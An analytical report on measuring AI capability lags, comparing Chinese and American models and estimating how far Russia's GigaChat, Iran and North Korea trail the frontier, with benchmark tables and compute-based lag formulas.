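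China has concentrated power and the world's second-strongest AI industry, which is a serious problem for Kiselev's institutional argument that regimes where a small circle holds all the power are "destined for technological stagnation". China also has a much larger market and more private capital than Russia. T-Bank published its best-known models after Tinkov had lost control of the bank, so a change of owner under political pressure doesn't always stop technical work.

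In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM, a free language model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained for 65 days on 800 A100s. It built the model under much the same institutions Russia has today, but with chips bought legally before the embargo. Yandex was already behind, since OpenAI had described the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 two years earlier. Weak institutions probably help explain that gap. They also help explain why private investors put so little into Russian AI and why so many engineers left, but stronger institutions would not let Sber buy Nvidia chips today.

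### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A simple model shows why this could hurt states with many engineers and few chips. Suppose research output depends equally on labour (L) and on the computing power available for experiments (C):

output = √(L × C)

If labour and computing power have equal weight in producing research, a leading company with as many researchers as a Russian one but 100 times the computing power produces √100, or 10 times, as much. If AI agents do the work, labour depends on chips too, so the company has 100 times the labour as well as 100 times the experiments, and produces 100 times as much. The equal weights are a guess, but AI agents widen the gap under any weights that give labour a role.

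Russia could run roughly 10,000 AI agents on 10,000 chips, so each added agent would take up about one chip that could have run an experiment. Russia already has more researchers than its chips can keep busy, so AI researchers would add little unless they chose better experiments than people do. If they did, Russia would get more from each chip, and an open-weight model could provide some of that benefit.

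Iran and North Korea might gain more from AI help with everyday engineering. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society points out in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that people who move between laboratories gain knowledge that papers leave out, such as which research questions are worth pursuing. A downloaded model could supply some of this knowledge to a team that has never worked abroad. It could also help a small group in Pyongyang repair software, adapt a model or connect different kinds of graphics cards. The group would still need thousands of chips to try out ideas for a frontier model, and a leading company could keep its best research agents to itself.

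## How the distance to the frontier is measured, and where China stands

The access lag of Russia, Iran and North Korea depends mainly on how far Chinese models trail American ones, because the best downloadable models are mostly Chinese. In 2026, published estimates of that gap ranged from about six weeks to eight months. The estimates differ mostly because people choose different tests and convert scores into time in different ways.

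### From test scores to months

To calculate a lag, researchers place old and new models on one scale of ability, then find the last date when the best American model scored no higher than the trailing model does now. The lag is the time since that date.

The first step is hard because tests become outdated. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure every model with one fixed set of benchmarks (standard tests), because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Today's models get nearly full marks on the tests of 2023, and every 2023 model would score close to zero on a test hard enough for today's models.

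Item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers, gets around this. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses a version of it to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. The method doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, so it can place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on the same scale even if they share few benchmarks.

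Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the second step works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The gap is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, when the American frontier passed K2.6's level, and more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, the last leading model that K2.6 outscored. Both answers are defensible because the frontier moves in jumps. A third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines.

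The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI recalculates them many times on random samples of the data, and treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these runs. Under this lenient rule, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average would be six months.

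These lags are all backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, so estimating it requires a forecast of the follower's pace. For Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of about five months. But if China's best models stayed on their trend, they would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April.

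### Three years of Epoch AI's index

American companies have made every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months over the three years to December 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and was longest just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

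Epoch AI earlier found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only three months between 2023 and October 2025. The seven-month average is longer, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Meta's Llama models, which are open and American, probably explain some of the difference. The matching rule may explain more, because Epoch AI's comparison between countries counted two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. A fall from seven months to four in 2026 would therefore be partly an effect of the method.

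Epoch AI's average gap in points is easier to interpret. Between January and May 2026, the best closed model led the best open one by an average of eight points (90% range 7 to 11). That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, uses a simpler version of the same theory. It gives each model one number for ability (θ) and each task one number for difficulty (δ), and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then converts ability to points, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task and a 200-point lead about three times. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of three to one.

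CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 60% of the time. V4's overall ability was close to GPT-5's, so CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier.

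The individual tests differ enormously in how well they separate the models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
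| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; mostly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Based on the first three rows alone, DeepSeek appears to have almost caught up. The results it published, on tests it chose, gave a similar impression, with V4 about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek was more cautious and estimated that V4 was three to six months behind.

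CAISI's figure is open to objection because CAISI belongs to the U.S. Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. CAISI also keeps some of its tests secret, including PortBench, so outsiders cannot rerun them. Its choice of fields affects the result too. Hacking counts for a fifth of the total, as much as all of mathematics, so a company that puts little effort into its models' hacking skills will look further behind in CAISI's figure than it does to its customers.

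Several facts still support CAISI's findings. It chose its set of tests before it saw the results. It ran V4 on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the low scores on other tests. V4 also did badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which come from an independent foundation. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Even without any dishonesty, a company that trains its model on thousands of exercises resembling a well-known test will improve its score on that test more than its performance on other work.

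In July CAISI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it solved 42% of PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Overall it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time, so the Chinese frontier's lag on CAISI's tests shrank by about two months between April and June.

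### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived a month later and set off a much larger argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, in a ranking of website-building ability. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

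The estimates for this one model varied a great deal:

- On the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, by scaling01's calculation. At the time, tasks for agents and short coding problems made up 58% of that index.
- On the ECI, scaling01 found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months between the trend lines.
- Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* thought that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.
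- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as the best guess.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, chemistry, biology or long documents. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

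K3 was well behind the best American models in hacking, the ability that most worries governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American government institutes ran together before Moonshot released the weights. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, on an average of 20 of the 41, while K3 did so on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

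K3 completed the whole simulated attack, on a network with no active defenders, once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. K3 could therefore probably break into a small, badly protected company without help, and anyone can now download the model. The institutes switched off the American models' filters for these tests, so the gap between K3 and what ordinary customers can get those models to do is smaller than these results show.

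Fedasiuk's title therefore holds for building websites but not for mathematics or hacking. The scaling01 estimate of four to five months seems the best single figure for K3, because it covers the widest range of abilities and accounts for how hard each test is, but it rests on a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2.

Testers usually run models at maximum effort, which lets the models reason at length before answering. This raises scores but takes a lot of computing power. On Artificial Analysis's current index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much. K3's published scores also come from maximum effort. A state short of chips may have to run the same model at a lower setting or for fewer users, so its practical lag can be longer than the published one.

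Trend lines can also mislead. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin offered the date as a joke, then repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks. The average gap across them had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period.

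Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap to the frontier on 3 December, using a new Artificial Analysis scale that keeps scores comparable over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these measurements count from the date a model becomes available to customers, but companies have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June. The ECI estimates are 161 for Mythos Preview and 160 for Fable 5. The lag of a Chinese model that reaches that level will be 3.5 months longer if it is counted from February instead of June.

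The backward-looking lag depends on when the leaders passed the follower's level, so any stronger models they have built since then, hidden or not, don't change it. For example, scaling01 points out that Mythos Preview made no difference to K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was nowhere near it. Hidden models matter much more to the forward-looking lag, since they raise the level that the follower has to reach.

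Chinese companies also finish their models before they publish them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but Artificial Analysis had tested the model by 27 October. American companies probably hold models longer, partly because they do more safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month. It seems reasonable to add one month to the published lags for most models, and three or more for those that the leading companies restrict because of their hacking ability.

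### A gap of 4 points in January and 18 in December

In January, Chinese models held three of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best was four points behind the leader. On 8 December they held none. The best Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Much of that change comes from the index itself. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5, which has harder tasks and takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. Private material had made up 45% before. The lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points on the old version and 12 on the new one, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. The 14-point increase since January therefore has three parts:

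| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| January to October, on version 4 | −1 |
| Switch to version 5 | +9 |
| 27 October to 8 December, on version 5 | +6 |

The nine points suggest that the old tests hid a gap that already existed, as CAISI's private tests had suggested in the spring. They do not reflect progress by American companies. On 70 scientific research tasks, the best American model solved 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%. On a set of very hard exam questions, the scores were 68% and 37%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%.

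The last six points of the gap come from new models. In six weeks the best American score rose from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. That is a large change in a short time, but the period includes a cluster of American releases in November.

Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. Huxiu reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to computing power. But if GLM-5.4 does use several times as much computing power per task, a developer with a few thousand chips could complete far fewer tasks with such a model.

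In months, the gap hardly seems to have changed:

| Date | Trailing model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
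| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

Only lags from the same source are comparable. Raschka's lags show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier when its weights came out than K3 had been in July. After release, a lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model, so in 29 days a 64-day lag becomes a 93-day lag.

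If the frontier is moving faster, the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz wrote of K3 that "the months are denser now". GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about ten points above K3's preliminary score, while the average gap between January and May was eight. Epoch AI's score for K3's successor might narrow the gap.

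### Why the gap may grow

Three developments could be pulling the American companies ahead. Their new defences against distillation may also have deprived Chinese laboratories of useful training data.

AI agents' share of research at the leading labs has grown quickly. Claude led less than 1% of model-development tasks at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision, according to Huxiu. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents did half a working day's work each day in May and 5.7 working days' work each day in October. If better models speed up the development of their successors, the developer with the best model gains most.

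The effect so far looks modest, though. Over the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter at OpenAI ran 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025. Agents' working time had grown elevenfold since May, so most of it was evidently not going into extra experiments. Not every extra experiment produces progress, either. Chinese laboratories also have capable agents. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run quickly on AI chips.

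Pretraining may also be improving faster. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from its own code. The research organisation METR calculated that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The record covers only one company and one kind of text, but faster progress in pretraining could matter a great deal for the gap. Mowshowitz judged that K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its pretraining. Distillation mostly helps with later training, so if the leaders' new gains come from pretraining, followers will have to find the same methods themselves or wait for someone to publish them.

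The third development is unequal computing power. According to a December study by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, reported by Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. Each company would have roughly 7 million H100 equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China a year earlier.

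AI-assisted research makes this inequality in computing power matter more. If research output is √(labour × computing power), then with equal numbers of human researchers, OpenAI or Anthropic would be about 2.2 times as productive as ByteDance's team and six times as productive as DeepSeek. If AI agents do the work instead, those figures become five and 36.

So far, however, differences in computing power have not produced equally large differences in capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, slightly above the 147.4 xAI's Grok 4 scored six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one eighty-fifth of the training compute, though its estimate for Grok 4 is rough. Grok 4 was unusually inefficient, but GPT-5 also took about 11 times as much compute as K2.5 and scored only two points higher. Algorithmic progress explains part of the difference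 in compute, and the leading labs had also already shown what works.

Six weeks of scores are too few to show whether the gap is really growing. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record in November. If a Chinese model matches it by March or April 2027, the lag will be back to the four to five months it was for K3. If none has matched it by the summer, the gap will have widened for the first time since 2024.

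## How far behind Russia, Iran and North Korea are

Of the three states, only Russia has published its own large language models, so outsiders can estimate its training lag from results. Its best model, Sber's GigaChat 4, is probably about 16 months behind the American frontier. For Iran and North Korea, outsiders can only estimate what their chips would allow.

### GigaChat and its debt to DeepSeek

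Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview in November 2025, according to its Hugging Face page (ai-sage, *GigaChat3*, 2025). The model has 702 billion parameters and uses about 36 billion of them for each token. Version 3.1, from March 2026, is the same size but has better post-training.

GigaChat 3 deliberately resembles DeepSeek's V3, a December 2024 model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The project's own description, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, calls the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on Sber's data. GigaChat 3 uses DeepSeek's method of compressing the record a model keeps of the text it has read. Like V3, it also learns to predict several tokens at a time, which speeds up its answers.

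The claim that Sber trained the GigaChat 3 models from scratch is probably true, although the Russia Program reported that some Sber models began as Chinese ones. GigaChat 3 differs in size from DeepSeek V3, so Sber can't simply have copied the weights. For later versions, Sber also published snapshots from partway through training, which outsiders can compare with DeepSeek's models.

The training data may be less independent. The GigaChat team used about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, or text written by other AI models, such as questions and answers about real documents. The team doesn't name those models. If they were Chinese, GigaChat was partly distilled from Chinese models.

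GigaChat 3.5, from July 2026, moved further from DeepSeek's design. It has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, and replaces some attention layers (the parts that relate each word to earlier ones) with a kind that needs less computation. Sber's Anton Frolov said the number of experiments had more than doubled to 1,500 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*).

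GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November, at a Sber conference covered in Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). It has 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. According to Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, the model handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a published Chinese technique. It also picks eight of 256 experts for each token and adds one shared expert, as DeepSeek V3 does. Sber's press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), instead describes a proprietary architecture with linear attention.

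### The rivals Sber chooses

Sber usually compares its models with Chinese ones that were already some months old:

| GigaChat version | Date | Main rival in Sber's tests | Rival's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MAX | March 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 |
| 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 |
| 4 | November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and others | April 2026 |

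In the GigaChat team's table, version 3.1 beat DeepSeek-V3-0324 by 67.6% to 64.8% on average, but the 67.6% doesn't match the scores listed above it. GigaChat averages 66.6% on the 11 tests that both models took, which cuts its lead to less than two points. More than three-quarters of that smaller lead comes from T-Math, a set of Russian olympiad problems on which GigaChat scored 30% and DeepSeek 15%. Version 3.1 was about equal to a DeepSeek model released a year earlier.

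Russian-language tests tend to favor GigaChat, but its ranking has slipped even on those. In November 2025 Sber announced that GigaChat 3 had placed first on MERA, a Russian benchmark from an industry alliance that Sber helped to found. GigaChat 3.1 scored higher than GigaChat 3, 0.712 against 0.683, but MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) ranks it 22nd. Sber's team recorded running the test on 32 embargoed H100s.

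The GigaChat team reported that version 3.5 averaged 60.1 on 15 tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. But the team ran V3.2 in its quick-answer mode, without the long reasoning that makes it much stronger. GigaChat 3.5 was weakest on tasks that require acting over many steps. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, it completed 13% of the tasks, while V3.2 completed 29%.

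On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model had scored higher than OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. If GigaChat 3.5 was no better than V3.2, it was therefore at least 15 months behind the frontier when it came out.

### Sber's claims about ChatGPT

Sber's comparisons with OpenAI's models are much more flattering. The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.670 on the MERA benchmark, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.642 and just behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a month old, at 0.682. These scores are weak evidence that Russia had almost reached the frontier, because MERA rewards knowledge of Russian, and Chinese, Russian and American models all scored in a narrow band near the top.

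In July 2026 Sber went further, and the GigaChat team announced that version 3.5 won 68.7% of comparisons with GPT-5. The figure averages four sets of prompts, and the judge was MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese language model that picked the answer it preferred. There are two good reasons to doubt that this measures ability:

- DeepSeek V3.2 beat GPT-5 almost as often, in 68.1% of comparisons. Yet in CAISI's tests DeepSeek's much later V4 Pro only reached GPT-5's level.
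- GigaChat 3.1 beat GPT-5 on 55.5% of one set of prompts, but fixed just 8.6% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 fixes 65 to 75% of them, depending on the set-up.

Judges of this kind reward pleasant, well-organised answers to everyday questions. Human raters made the same mistake when they rated early imitations of ChatGPT. The result still suggests that ordinary Russian users would find GigaChat about as agreeable as ChatGPT, which matters to a bank with a consumer app.

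### Where GigaChat 4 stands

GigaChat 4 is a large improvement. ITWeb reports that it ties DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for first place on Sber's general tasks, with 87 points, and leads in Russian conversation, with 86 points to Qwen 3.5's 82. Sber's comparison also includes GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4, but leaves out Kimi K3 and every American model.

The models' scores differ more on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 23.9% and DeepSeek 4.1 scored 43.4%, according to Antipov. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GigaChat 4 scored 71.3%, ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 at 61.8% but behind Mistral's model at 77.8%.

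American companies have published their own scores on these tests, so each one gives a rough date at which the frontier stood where GigaChat 4 stands now:

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Frontier at about that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.3% | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex, 77%) | 9 to 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, 81%) | 12 months |
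| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | July 2025 (Grok 4, 25% without tools) | 16 months |

The two shorter lags come from programming tests, which companies can train models for directly. The exam depends more on what a model learned in pretraining, the stage that a chip shortage limits most.

All of GigaChat 4's scores come from Sber, and they depend heavily on the test set-up. Antipov reports 64.7% for version 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but the GigaChat team's own card, published in July, lists 42.6%. On Terminal-Bench the figures are 30.3% and 13.5%. Sber may have used a separate reasoning version for the later, higher figures, or given the model better tools. The size of the apparent improvement from 3.5 to 4 therefore depends partly on which 3.5 score is used.

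CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag was two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own. If Sber's tests understate GigaChat 4's lag by as much, the true lag is between 12 and 21 months. Comparing GigaChat 4 with V4 Pro gives a similar answer. If the two really are equal, GigaChat 4 has reached the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released almost 16 months earlier. So 16 months is a reasonable central estimate. It would be about a month longer if the frontier includes models that American companies have built but not yet released.

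### YandexGPT

Yandex's models are harder to assess because the company has published less about them. *GigaChat Family*, a paper from a competing team, criticizes YandexGPT for a lack of transparency about its training methods and design. The criticism is fair for the larger models.

When Yandex launched YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025, it said it had started from the weights of an Alibaba Qwen model, so the Pro model, like T-Bank's, isn't evidence of what Russia can train alone. The small YandexGPT 5 Lite is better evidence because Yandex trained it from scratch. Training this 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about seven weeks on Yandex's Chervonenkis cluster.

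Sber's published comparisons with YandexGPT 5 Lite are mostly about speed. Sber's small model, GigaChat 3.1 Lightning, generates up to 3,958 tokens a second, compared with 3,081 for YandexGPT 5 Lite, according to FriendliAI's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*, which reproduces Sber's figures. Neither model is near the frontier, so GigaChat 4 is a better basis for estimating Russia's training lag.

### How much computing power GigaChat took

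At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining GigaChat 3.1 on 14 trillion tokens would have taken:

6 × (3.6 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 35% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s could do that in 50 days, or about seven weeks.

The token count of 14 trillion is the weak part of this calculation. It comes from a product listing, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, and Sber's own card for version 3.1 gives no total. The cloud company immers.cloud, which rents out the same model, gives a total of more than 20 trillion in *gigachat3 702b a36b preview*. Antipov writes that Sber raised its target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion for GigaChat 4, which suggests that version 3.5 used about 11 trillion. DeepSeek's models used around 15 trillion, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 417*, so 14 trillion is plausible for a model that follows DeepSeek's recipe.

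| Version | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute | Time on 2,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 36 billion | 14 trillion (11 to 20) | 3.0 × 10^24 (2.4 to 4.3) | 50 days (39 to 71) |
| 3.5 | 28 billion | 11 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 31 days |
| 4 | 41 billion | 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 81 days |

The uncertainty over tokens therefore changes the answer by less than a factor of two. The times could be shorter for version 3.5, because Sber trained it with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. None of these figures includes later training.

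Two thousand H100s are about a fifth of Russia's estimated stock, so Sber could easily carry out the runs. Renting that many for 81 days would cost about $9 million at foreign prices. Three days before the launch, Vedomosti reported that outside experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4 to 6 billion roubles, or roughly $50 million to $75 million. If they are right, the final pretraining run was a small part of the cost, and most of the money was spent on experiments, later training, data and salaries.

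### Estimating a lag from computing power

A simple formula can give a rough lag for a state that publishes no models and so can't be benchmarked. It assumes that the leaders' training compute grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor a each year. F is the compute used in a frontier training run today, and S is the compute used in the largest run the state can manage.

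Going back t years, the leaders' runs were smaller by a factor of g^t and their methods less efficient by a factor of a^t. The state's run therefore matches the frontier of t years ago when S = F ÷ (g × a)^t. Solving for t gives:

lag = ln(F ÷ S) ÷ (ln g + ln a)

If a state has a 100-fold shortfall, and each year compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold, its lag is ln 100 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) = 4.61 ÷ 2.71, or 1.7 years.

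The formula assumes that the state knows today's best methods. If its methods are m years out of date, the numerator increases by m × ln a. At the same growth rates, methods that are a year out of date add about five months to the lag.

Current inputs are harder to find because the companies don't publish the size of their 2026 runs. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from those levels, a frontier run in November 2026 would take between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. GigaChat 4's pretraining used 110 to 940 times less compute than that. Another approach is to compare a state's whole stock of chips with the roughly 7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control by the end of the year.

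The last column of the table uses a yearly improvement in methods of tenfold instead of threefold, a guess prompted by the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining.

| Comparison | Shortfall | Lag, methods improving 3× a year | Lag, methods improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 100 | 20 months | 14 months |
| GigaChat 4 and a run extrapolated from GPT-5 | 110 | 21 months | 14 months |
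| GigaChat 4 and a run extrapolated from Grok 4 | 940 | 30 months | 21 months |
| Russia, 10,000 H100e | 700 | 29 months | 20 months |
| Iran before the war, 1,000 H100e | 7,000 | 39 months | 27 months |
| North Korea, 100 H100e | 70,000 | 49 months | 34 months |

A state with a tenth as many chips falls only about 10 months further behind, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of chips. Faster progress shortens the lag in months but doesn't narrow the gap in ability.

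DeepSeek's lag offers a check on the formula. DeepSeek has about one thirty-sixth of the computing power of OpenAI or Anthropic, so with the lower rate of progress the formula puts it 16 months behind. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. The formula probably overstates the lag of a competent follower, because the follower can read what others publish, distil their models and avoid their failed experiments, and because the leaders use many of their chips to serve customers. Halving Russia's 29 months as well gives about 15, close to the estimate from GigaChat 4's benchmarks. But this is only one check, and the formula's longer results are a reason to extend the upper end of Russia's range from 21 months to 24.

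### Iran's models

Iranian researchers have published many Persian language models, but most of those that can write text start from foreign weights. PersianMind, from the University of Tehran in 2024, adapts Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its developers added 10,000 Persian tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian, using four gaming graphics cards. Dorna, from the Tehran company Part, adapts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in a similar way.

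PersianMind's extra training took roughly 10^20 FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of what GigaChat 3.1 needed. The training made a model downloaded from Meta more useful in Persian, but most of PersianMind's abilities still came from the original model.

Iranians have trained smaller models from scratch. Part's TookaBERT, also from 2024, is a Persian version of BERT, a design Google published in 2018. Such models sort, search and label text rather than hold conversations, so comparing them with GPT-5 or GigaChat makes little sense. Sharif University also trained Persian models before the April 2026 airstrike, but no size or test score has been published, so outsiders can't tell how far behind they are.

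No one can measure Iran's training lag. The formula's 39 months assume that Iran had 1,000 H100s in one well-connected cluster and could use them for a single run. Such a cluster could have repeated GigaChat 3.1's pretraining in about 100 days. Iran has the engineers to attempt this, but there is no evidence that it had the cluster, and what survived the war is unknown. A lag of three years or more seems a sensible guess for a model trained entirely in Iran. The halving that worked for DeepSeek shouldn't apply to Iran, because DeepSeek had thousands of good chips to learn to train large models on.

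### North Korea's programs

North Korea has published research papers but no general language model. The nearest thing is Ryongnamsan, a translation program from Kim Il Sung University that uses a neural network. Translation programs are related to today's language models but need far less data and computing power. State television has also shown researchers at the university studying ChatGPT, which suggests they were following the field by using a foreign product.

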